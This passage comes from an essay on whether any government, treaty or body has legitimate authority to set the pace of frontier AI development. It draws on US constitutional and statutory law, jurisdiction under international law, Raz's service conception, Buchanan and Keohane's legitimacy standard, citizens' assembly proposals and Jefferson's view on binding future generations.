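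The main obstacle to his argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to rebuild their pens lived elsewhere. The producers asked the Supreme Court for a rule against almost any state law that in practice controls commerce outside the state. All nine justices refused, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that many state laws, perhaps most, have that effect in a national market.

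Frazier replies in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that California's law left pork producers free to keep most of their methods and did not change the product. Farmers can build new pens for Californians, he argues, but training two frontier models is "a billion dollar undertaking". The two cases differ less than he suggests, because the pork producers had also alleged that their supply chain was too integrated to separate Californian pigs from others, so that even farmers who did not want to sell to California would have to comply. They lost anyway, although four justices would have let them try to prove that the law's burden on interstate commerce outweighed its local benefits. That test remains available and is probably the better route for a challenge to a state AI law.

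A waiting period also fits Frazier's argument awkwardly because a company can move its automated research from California to Texas. He may be right that nobody can train separate Californian and Texan versions of one model, but research can be moved. If a Californian waiting period covers only research done in California, companies can easily avoid it. If it covers research that Californian companies do anywhere, it regulates conduct in other states without even a sale to connect that conduct to California, and *Ross* gives such a law much less support.

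In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Frazier concedes that scholars and courts disagree about which part of the Constitution limits a state's reach, and that the Supreme Court has given little guidance. But he denies that Congress's failure to act allows a state to step in. As an example of what he calls a "savior complex", he cites the sponsor of a New York AI bill, who hoped to keep "everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe". This is weak evidence of overreach, because a state's law can benefit people elsewhere without requiring anything of them, just as a city that cleans up its river also helps the towns downstream.

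Defenders of state power give more weight to what happens if the states don't regulate. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that jurisdictions trying different rules can learn from each other, and that a federal ban on state rules may leave no rules at all. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban of this kind. Garekar (2026) reported in September, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, that the president had rejected calls to slow AI and that Congress remained divided. This makes Hung's worry more concrete, because reserving the question of pace for the federal government means, for now, that no government sets it.

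It also does not follow that the president alone may set aside state laws. A post on the legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce by legislation. The post therefore distinguishes between Justice Department suits against state laws that discriminate against outsiders and suits that ask judges to weigh the burdens of a neutral law.

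Frazier objects to rules made by legislators whom the people affected cannot vote out. If that principle is sound, it limits Congress as well as California, since he also observes that billions of people around the world may use an American model. A voter in Lagos has no more say in Congress than a Texan has in the California legislature. The American Constitution makes Congress supreme over the states, so Frazier has a legal reason to apply the principle only within the country. But his principle of consent gives the United States no right to set the pace for anyone outside its borders.

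### Three gaps between effects and pace

Even a state with all these powers would have to bridge three gaps to reach a right over the pace of machine intelligence.

The pace of frontier AI depends on the leading laboratory, which may be foreign and have no customers in the state that wants to slow it. In *Empagran*, a cartel's effects in the United States did not entitle American courts to hear claims about its independent effects in other countries. By the same reasoning, a state that may restrain a foreign laboratory because of a danger at home does not gain a general power over AI research abroad.

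Harmful uses also differ from the rate of improvement, but the difference matters much more abroad than at home. On its own territory, a state can regulate before a harmful use occurs. Governments limit how fast people drive and how many fish they catch in a season, and they could in principle limit how fast companies improve AI. Under the effects principle, a state's power to regulate conduct abroad depends on the effects of that conduct, and the rate of improvement is a poor guide to harmful effects. A model that designs better medicines can raise measured capability as much as one that breaks into banks. A limit on the rate itself would restrain the developers of both models, although the state may have grounds for complaint against only one.

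Finally, holding power now does not establish a right to hold it permanently. A government can regulate a foreign laboratory on the basis of its effects only while those effects last. If the laboratory closes, or engineers find a reliable way to contain its models, that basis disappears. Territorial power lasts longer, but it belongs to whoever governs the territory at the time, and a future government may use it differently.

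A defender of state power could answer that this makes little practical difference, because any rule strict enough to prevent certain effects already sets the pace. If Europe refused every model that had not passed a two-year safety test, companies that needed European customers would plan their research around the test. A country with most of the world's leading laboratories would slow the frontier by regulating its own companies. *Ross* partly supports this reply, since the justices accepted that a law may in practice control behaviour far outside the state that passed it.

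The reply is right that influence can be large, but it overstates how long that influence lasts. Suppose one country has the four leading laboratories, and the next best, which is abroad, is six months behind. If the country stops its laboratories from advancing, the best model in the world stops improving for about six months. Then the foreign laboratory catches up, and the frontier advances at that laboratory's pace. The delay would be longer if the foreign laboratory had been learning from the leaders, as Lifland and colleagues expect of Chinese companies. Its length would still depend on choices that the regulating country does not control.

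Influence of this kind isn't authority either. A company that follows a European rule so that it can sell in Europe can stop when the sales are no longer worth it, and it breaks no duty to Europe by leaving the market. An Iowa farmer who sells no pork in California has no duty to obey California law, even if her buyer insists that she follow it. Many different actors also influence the pace of AI. The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines that print advanced chips, and a Taiwanese manufacturer decides how many chips to make. If influence conferred authority, both would have a right to set the pace, and an AI developer couldn't know which of them to follow.

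The reply does show that a legislature can't deny responsibility for the effects it expects its rules to have abroad. If Congress knows that a domestic cap will delay a medicine in India by a year, it has a reason to count that delay against the cap, even though no Indian has a duty to obey the cap.

### Whether existing American statutes reach training

A state may have jurisdiction over a training run under international law even if none of its officials has the legal power to restrict it. The AI Futures Project wrote in a post that Washington could order American companies to slow their frontier work immediately and with little preparation. A reader objected that no statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. He expected officials to fall back on the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and he thought both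 were poorly suited to the task.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that under the Act's main provision the government can put its own orders first, make companies accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president thinks necessary. Officials used the allocation power during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, but have barely used it since.

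The reader's main objection was that this power exists to make factories produce more, whereas a pacing rule would make data centres produce less. Wartime rationing weakens that objection somewhat, because it left civilian factories with less metal. But the government took that metal to build weapons. A cap on research compute would take chips from one use even though they weren't needed for another, and the Act's text gives no clear sign that Congress intended this.

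The most prominent recent threat to use the Act against an AI company was meant to obtain a model rather than restrict AI development. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to get its model on the Pentagon's terms, despite the company's refusal to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government could more easily defend demanding the existing model on new terms than forcing Anthropic to retrain it. His analysis doesn't settle whether the Act would allow a ban on training, but he notes that courts distrust claims of vast power that rest on ambiguous wording.

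President Biden's executive order had used a different part of the Act, on information-gathering, to make companies report on their training runs. President Trump later rescinded the order. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours light regulation, argues that Biden lacked statutory authority even for some of the order's provisions. An analysis in Lawfare calls the Act an unlikely basis for a stable system of government review. The Act's authorisation was due to run out in September 2026, though CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* shows the administration planning to use it for fuel production in October.

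IEEPA looks weaker still. It lets the president regulate certain transactions with a foreign link after declaring an emergency, and President Trump used it to impose tariffs. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* reports the vote as 6 to 3. The Court's opinion, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), repeats an appeals court's objection that the tariffs were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". The same objection would apply to a president who used an emergency to claim control over the speed of AI research.

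Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow, because the Court treated tariffs as taxes and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. A compute cap is not a tax, so that reasoning would not directly apply to it. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) says the decision may limit delegated powers well beyond trade, although the justices were too divided to settle the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Even on the narrow reading, IEEPA requires a foreign link, so it is a poor fit for a rule on an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas. It would better suit a rule on foreign customers who rent those chips.

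New legislation would remove most of these doubts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation. The executive has nevertheless gained some control over releases without a new statute. A June executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described a de facto licensing system under a framework that the administration had not published. Companies may comply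 because they fear the consequences of refusing, but their compliance doesn't show that the government has the legal power to demand it.

### Code, speech and research

Congress must respect the First Amendment's protection of speech, which covers some computer code. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court agreed with him that source code is expression. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so it set no binding national rule, but two appeals courts later held that the First Amendment protects code to some extent because people use it to exchange ideas. They added that courts may consider what the code does when a computer runs it.

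Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. It probably doesn't protect a model's weights, since people don't use billions of numbers to communicate with each other, and it doesn't cover chips. On this view, limiting compute is fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. So is requiring companies to get approval before they release a model, if the process has proper procedural safeguards.

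Limits on publishing research are much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as a classic *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before anyone has spoken. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper that makes training 5% more efficient may bring dangerous AI closer, but it would be hard to prove that it poses an immediate threat. Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty that would restrict AI research, so he has identified the part of his own treaty that American courts are most likely to strike down. Ratifying the treaty would not solve this, because the Supreme Court has held since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution's guarantees.

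### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has limited its own officials further. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computing resources include chips, software and algorithms, and an interest counts as compelling only if the government cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that an earlier version required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The final Act requires only a risk management policy for these systems.

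If a Montana agency imposed a waiting period on frontier models, it could easily argue that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that audits or better security would not be enough. The scope of the Act's protection of "lawful purposes" is also uncertain. If a new law forbids a use of computers, that use may no longer be lawful and so may lose the protection. But if courts read the Act that way, any ban could escape its test, which the legislature can hardly have wanted.

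According to Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, local officials complain that the Act hampers their power to regulate data centres, even though it expressly allows action against nuisances that data centres cause.

Other states have been slower to follow. Arizona passed a narrower law that stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reported similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that had failed in committee. New Hampshire's 2026 bill did not become law either (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). Montana's Act binds only the state and its local governments, so it could not stop Congress from enacting a waiting period that also applied in Montana.

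### Jurisdiction in the three test cases

The waiting-period law passes this check most easily. A national legislature may regulate research on its territory and, within limits, research that its own companies do abroad. The main limit concerns subsidiaries. If an American company owns a laboratory in London through a separate British company, international law normally treats the laboratory as British, and Congress would need some further connection to the United States to regulate it. The waiting-period law would not apply to a purely foreign laboratory, however much that laboratory contributed to the worldwide pace of machine intelligence. Because it leaves researchers free to publish, it mostly avoids the prior-restraint problem. In the United States, it would be much safer legally as an Act of Congress than as a presidential order under an old statute.

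Jurisdiction under the compute treaty comes from consent. Each member agrees to the cap and enforces it on its own territory, and it can let foreign inspectors in, which solves the problem that *Lotus* left. But a treaty imposes no duties on a state that hasn't joined. Members may refuse to sell chips to outsiders, since they control their own exports. To declare a foreign training run illegal, they would need the effects principle, and their case would be weak at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that cap, and anyone has been able to download it since January 2025 without a catastrophe. The case would strengthen as better algorithms made a run of that size more dangerous, or if members objected only to much larger runs.

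The permanent pacing authority would need jurisdiction over everyone, which no recognised legal ground provides. International law lets any state punish a few crimes, such as piracy, no matter where they happen or who commits them, but states have never included AI research. A group of governments couldn't create the authority by pooling their powers either, because they can't hand over a power that none of them has. If every state joined, the authority could claim almost all territory, but it would depend entirely on consent from governments that may not exist in fifty years.

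## Check whether those bound now have reason to accept the rule-maker

A government can have jurisdiction over a laboratory, but it lacks authority if the engineers' only reason to comply is fear of a fine. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) divides the right to rule into two parts. An institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to follow them, and those people must have *content-independent* reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. Such reasons hold whatever someone thinks of the particular rule, like a player's reason to obey the referee.

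A pacing body would need this kind of support, because engineers will dispute every number it sets. If companies observed a 60-day wait only when they agreed with that number, none could count on the others to wait.

The source of these reasons determines how far an authority over pace could reach and when it would end.

### Consent and votes

On the consent view, a body has authority over those who agreed to it. A company that signs a pacing agreement or a state that ratifies a treaty can give a body authority over pace, but only over the signatories and only for what they signed. A state that accepts a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has not accepted a cap of 10²², which officials might want a few years later as algorithms improve. The treaty could let officials revise the cap, but then the state has consented only to the procedure for revising it, and may be bound by caps it would never have signed.

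Buchanan and Keohane doubt that the consent of governments is enough. Many governments abuse the people they govern and have no right to rule them, so they have no legitimacy to pass on by signing. Weak democracies often sign because staying out would hurt them too much, as with the World Trade Organization. A small country would be in the same position if it had to join a compute treaty or lose its supply of AI chips. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might have to reaffirm a treaty periodically. This would suit a treaty on AI, because both the danger from AI and the burden of a cap can change within a year or two of signing.

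Democratic authorisation allows an elected legislature to bind people who voted against it, because everyone had an equal say in a decision that all of them had to share. A national law on the pace of machine intelligence can therefore bind a company that lobbied against it. This authority does not extend beyond the electorate, and it lasts only until a later majority repeals the law.

People have less reason to accept a rule-maker as voters' influence over it weakens. Suppose voters elect a legislature, the legislature creates an agency, the agency appoints a panel, and the panel extends a 60-day wait to two years. The voters did not choose two years. Buchanan and Keohane call this the problem of bureaucratic discretion and think it is worse in international bodies, where the chain of delegation is longer. A legislature can shorten the chain by making every extension expire unless its members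 vote to keep it.

National polls suggest that Congress could find support for a law on the pace of AI, but public opinion can't replace a vote or authorise anyone to impose such a law. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters each worded the question differently, and an answer of "too fast" doesn't show which rule a respondent would accept or what they would give up for it.

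### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. A directive binds someone if she is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by deciding for herself what to do. Raz adds that the matter must be one where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. For example, a matchmaker with excellent judgement has no authority over whom you marry.

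Only the reasons a person really has count, whether or not she admits them. For example, an AI developer has reason not to endanger other people's lives even if its chief executive thinks the danger is imaginary. A pacing agency could help the developer act on that reason in two ways.

An agency that sees test results from every company might know more than any one of them, and could spot a danger that each has missed. But the companies often know more than any official. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. By the same reasoning, an engineer who understands a training method better than the inspectors do would have little reason to defer to them about it.

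An agency could also coordinate the laboratories. A laboratory can't make its rivals wait, however much it knows. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. If they meant it, each of their companies has a reason to slow down along with the others, and a common rule would help them do so. A laboratory's expertise doesn't exempt it from such a rule, just as a racing driver has the same reason as anyone else to stop at a red light.

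Authority of this kind is piecemeal and varies from person to person and from subject to subject. The book chapter *Raz’s “Service Conception” of Authority* points out that on Raz's view there is not even a general obligation to obey the law. A waiting period might bind three laboratories racing at the frontier but not a hospital team whose model is years behind and endangers nobody. It might bind the hospital team too if inspectors could police the frontier only by applying one rule to all. Its authority over the three laboratories would lapse if a fourth openly ignored it and made their waiting pointless, or if researchers found a way to build advanced systems safely. A lasting right to set the pace for everyone would be almost impossible to establish on this account, because on every future occasion each person would have to follow the reasons that apply to her better by obeying the institution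 than by using her own judgement.

Critics think Raz makes authority too easy to acquire. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, rejects Raz's test both as a reason for an individual to accept an authority and as an account of what makes a state legitimate. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. The case of pacing machine intelligence shows why someone might agree. A self-appointed committee of brilliant safety researchers who met in secret and always chose the best speed might well pass the test, but many people would still think the committee had wronged them by giving them no say.

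Raz can answer part of this objection, because he also holds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises Raz over this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and explains it as requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy. The secret committee would fail this requirement. A government agency that based its waiting periods on classified tests might also fail it, since a company that sees only the result can't tell whether the agency judges better than the company's own staff.

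### When a decision affects everyone

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on AI and the public, contains the line "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." Political theorists discuss a broader version, the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, even if it doesn't bind them. This principle explains why a town should consult the village downstream before building a sewage works.

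The principle is hard to apply to AI because almost everyone is affected. A waiting period in the United States might delay a medicine in Peru and also lower the risk of a catastrophe there. If every affected person gets an equal vote, the electorate is the whole world. Americans would have about 4% of the votes, and India and China together would have more than a third. The principle is also circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, but somebody has to draw up the list of voters before they can decide anything. In 1983 the political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the *boundary problem*.

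Buchanan and Keohane see no prospect of a world electorate. No political structure could now organize one, and a federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones. People across the world do not habitually discuss public questions as one community, and they do not agree that they want a global government.

The principle has several weaker versions. One gives a vote only to people whom the rule binds. That makes the electorate manageable, but it leaves the Peruvian patient with no say, which is the problem the principle was meant to solve. Another gives people votes in proportion to their stake. But if the main danger is that everyone dies, almost everyone has the same enormous stake, so the electorate is again almost the whole world. A third requires decision-makers to consider outsiders' interests, explain themselves and answer criticism, without giving outsiders a vote.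 Buchanan and Keohane develop this version, and say that, at least for now, a global institution can be legitimate without the participation of everyone it affects.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

They offer their standard only for the time being. It first requires the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. A few such states may refuse without making the institution illegitimate, but a body that sets the pace of machine intelligence would normally lose its legitimacy if most democracies left it.

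Besides having consent, the institution must not persistently violate the least disputed human rights, so a body that enforced its research limits by imprisoning scientists without trial would fail. It must also provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get. A pacing body would have a weaker claim if governments could get the same safety at much lower cost through better security and audits. Finally, the institution's conduct must match its stated goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A pacing body that fined start-ups and excused the largest laboratories would have the same fault.

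Buchanan and Keohane treat these requirements as strong presumptions, because an institution with serious faults may still deserve support if the alternative is bad enough. Defenders of pacing could rely heavily on this exception, since the alternative they fear is extinction. But Buchanan and Keohane also want reason to believe that the institution is able and willing to correct its faults.

Outsiders can check all this only if they have information. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds it to a seller who won't let a mechanic examine a used car, because in both cases people can reasonably assume the worst. But a pacing body would hold secrets about dangerous models and about gaps in its inspections, and publishing those gaps would help companies cheat. The presumption in favour of openness can be rebutted, so the body could keep the details of a weapons-related test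 secret while publishing how often it refused a training run, on what grounds, and how its refusals compared with outside experts' advice.

People outside the institution must also be able to challenge both its goals and its methods. For example, a body founded to slow AI would need a way to consider arguments that slowing AI had become a mistake, and to act on them.

The standard could therefore support an international body that sets the pace of machine intelligence, though with limited powers. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately use a weaker idea of legitimacy than philosophers usually apply to states, because global institutions generally don't use force. A body that met their standard would give states and companies a reason to follow its rules, but it would need a further argument to justify sending troops to close a data centre.

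### Companies that set the pace by default

The leading companies now have more influence over the pace of machine intelligence than anyone else. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) criticizes private firms for making decisions of constitutional importance "on schedules the public does not set and cannot see".

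Philosophers call a body a *de facto* authority if people generally obey its commands because many of them believe it has a right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from authority in the moral sense. AI companies control the pace, but they don't have even de facto authority over it, because they don't command the public to do anything. Their best argument for having authority is expertise, which on Raz's account could matter for a narrow technical question. It matters less for the speed of the whole field, because a company that profits from going faster is badly placed to act on other people's reasons for caution.

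The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not change who holds this control. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino lists the four layers of checks to which they committed their companies: staff monitor what models do during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. None of these layers limits speed, so a company could comply in full and still double its rate of progress.

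The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the president called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". The president may be right that it is morally binding, since a public promise gives whoever made it a reason to keep it. But the promise covers audits and binds only six companies. Even the outside auditors report to the company's board. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

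The accord mentions possible later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks before legislators made it binding, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. If the six companies later agreed on a pace, their consent would give that agreement authority over them, but not over a seventh company.

### One government acting for everyone, and China's objection

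If Chinese laboratories learn as much from American models as Lifland and colleagues expect, the American government alone could slow AI development far beyond its own companies. The essay *America First*, whose author admits that this is speculation, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

A high figure would show that Washington had control, but not that it had a right to set the pace. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the means and nobody else is acting. Concluding that the United States must slow AI because only it can would be an example. They also note that democracies answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect foreigners' interests, so an American majority for a slower pace would be little evidence of what Indians or Nigerians have reason to accept.

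China has directly objected to the calls for pacing. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* (not the employees' July statement of the same name) reports that Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that such fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Chinese leaders have also spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, according to *America First*.

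A suspect motive doesn't make a rule wrong. If unrestrained AI research could kill everyone, Chinese citizens have a reason to want it slowed, whoever proposes it. The objection also doesn't apply if Congress slows American companies, since that does China no injustice. But motive does affect whether a rule-maker has authority. On Raz's account, an agency binds Chinese laboratories only if it helps them act on their own reasons, and an agency meant partly to keep them behind is unlikely to do that.

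The strength of the complaint about injustice also depends on the rule. Suppose an American company scores 200 on a capability index and a Chinese company scores 100. If both may improve by 10% a year, the gap grows from 100 points to 110 after one year, so an apparently equal speed limit favours the leader. A fixed ceiling of 200 would favour the Chinese company, which could catch up while its rival stood still. China could reasonably reject the first rule and accept the second.

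The American government doesn't want the role in any case. The same TechRadar article reports that President Trump refuses to slow down because, in his words, "whoever wins AI, wins".

### Asking the world's public

Some proposals give the public a formal part in the decision. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and which the draft treaty would put into practice, requires strong public support to lift its ban on superintelligence but not to impose it. If "strong" meant two-thirds, a ban that 51% of voters had favoured would survive after 60% had turned against it. A defender can answer that voters can lift an unnecessary ban later but may be unable to undo superintelligence. That is a good reason for a higher threshold for lifting the ban, but it doesn't settle which public must give that support. The United States, for example,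 has only about one in 25 of the world's people.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly. They think companies and countries keep racing because they are in a *stag hunt*, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but each will give up if they doubt the others. Their remedy is to assure each side that the others will cooperate, which requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and use the laboratories' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

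An illustration with invented payoffs shows what this claim depends on. The numbers are what one company or country gains:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival paces with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pacing is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. A credible witness could make each side that confident that the other will pace, without forcing anyone to do so.

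If falling behind would be a disaster, as Amodei fears a Chinese lead would be, the 0 becomes −4, and pacing is the better choice only if p is above six-sevenths, about 86%. Assurance still works, but it has to be very good. If instead a government values victory so highly that racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, and a witness can't help. Trump's remark about winning suggests payoffs like these. Landemore and Tang's case depends on his being wrong about his own country's interests, and they argue that he is, since a temporary lead might ruin the leader too.

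Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, had already described a route to a global assembly. The process would cover what AI is for and who should govern it, and pace would be only one part of that. The first stage would use AI models to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement within months, with results broken down by region. People would then deliberate online in real time, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Ideally, the United Nations would convene this global assembly.

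There are precedents for parts of this, though none had to restrain a superpower. Meta ran online deliberations in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in one week. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* made a similar proposal in 2025 and counted more than 200 climate assemblies worldwide.

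Landemore concedes that the people consulted may be unrepresentative, that AI models compress the world's moral diversity, and that a few laboratories would control the models doing the drafting. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected the exclusion of women.

Another difficulty is that selection by lot may not make people representatives. In *Politics Without Politicians*, an interview, Landemore recalls how the president of France's National Assembly answered a member of a citizens' assembly who wanted more power: "You represent the diversity of the country, but you are not representatives". Voters can remove a legislator but not a citizen who was chosen by lottery and has since gone home. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues for studying enduring democratic publics rather than focusing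 on temporary assemblies. In a world assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population, roughly 170 would come from China, and they might not be able to criticise their government's AI policy and return home safely.

An assembly would also be too slow for some decisions about pace. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August, argues that assemblies are suited to deciding questions of value, such as how much risk a society will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are not suited to diagnosing a technical incident or choosing an emergency response, although they can set limits on emergency powers beforehand. Under this division, an assembly might decide what chance of catastrophe is tolerable, and officials would decide whether that means waiting 30 days or 90.

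Landemore herself says the resulting document would bind as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation rather than courts, which falls short of authority over a laboratory. She also expects states that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. Those penalties might work, but a poor country that joined to keep its chip supply would be consenting under the pressure that Buchanan and Keohane describe.

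António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has also called for global governance of AI. He can convene governments but can't bind them. The General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and the United States and China can each veto a binding decision of the Security Council. Any authority a global framework had would come from the states that accepted it.

### If nobody may slow AI, may anyone impose its speed?

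Supporters of pacing may reply to the sceptic that if nobody has authority to slow AI, then nobody has authority to impose its present speed on everyone else either.

This overlooks the difference between authority and liberty. A company that trains a better model claims the freedom to act but doesn't give anyone orders. People can have that freedom without having a right to rule. A novelist who publishes a book every year may force her rivals to write faster, but she needs no authority over them to do it.

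The comparison with the novelist fails once a company endangers other people. A factory that doubles its smoke does not command its neighbours either, but they still have a complaint. So even if nobody has a right to set the pace, it does not follow that companies may go as fast as they like. That conclusion needs its own defence, such as evidence that the risk is small or that the people exposed to it have accepted it.

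It still doesn't give a government authority over the companies. Even if neither side has authority, outsiders may be permitted to use coercion when the danger is grave enough. The lack of authority is a reason to build an institution that could have it, as Landemore and Tang conclude.

### Authority in the three test cases

The waiting-period law has the best claim to legitimacy. An elected legislature has authority over companies in its own country, including those that opposed the law. Raz's account also supports the law, because the heads of several leading laboratories say they want to slow down together and a common wait would help them do it. That support weakens if foreign rivals catch up during the wait. The main threat to the law's legitimacy is that an agency could keep extending the wait without a new vote. Foreigners affected by the delay have no duty under the law, but they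 can fairly ask the legislature to consider them.

By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the Chinese government's signature on the compute treaty can't by itself give Chinese researchers a reason to comply, because that government is undemocratic. The treaty's authority over them would have to come from the safety it provided and its openness to challenge. On Raz's view, small users would also need a reason to accept it. A university team that owns 20 H100s isn't dangerous, so its reason to submit to monitoring is that inspectors can't otherwise tell it apart from teams that are. Requiring members to reaffirm the treaty every few years would considerably strengthen its claim to authority. So would naming a body to judge when superintelligence had become safe and requiring it to publish reasons that outsiders could contest.

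The permanent pacing authority fails all four tests of legitimacy. Not everyone alive would consent to it, let alone people not yet born. There is no world electorate to authorise it, and even if there were, a later majority could not take the power back. Raz's test would require it to judge better than everyone it binds for as long as it exists, and nobody could know at its founding that it would. Buchanan and Keohane rely on critics outside the institution, but because nobody could amend its power, those critics could show that its goal had become harmful and still be unable to change it.

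## Check whether the rule may bind those who come later

If a legislature passes a pacing law in 2027, the law has authority over the people who elected that legislature. By 2050 many of them will be dead, and millions of people who never voted on the law may be living under it. The sceptic denies a *lasting* right, so it matters whether the earlier group's decision can bind the people who come later.

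### Jefferson, Madison and Paine

In the letter *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789), Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. His premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it produces without owning it, so each generation may farm the land but may not leave it burdened with debts.

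To work out how long a decision can last, Jefferson used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that listed 23,994 deaths and the age at each. He imagined a society with that many births a year, whose members die at the ages in the table. It would always contain 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. After that, most adults would have had no say in a decision made that day. Jefferson concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

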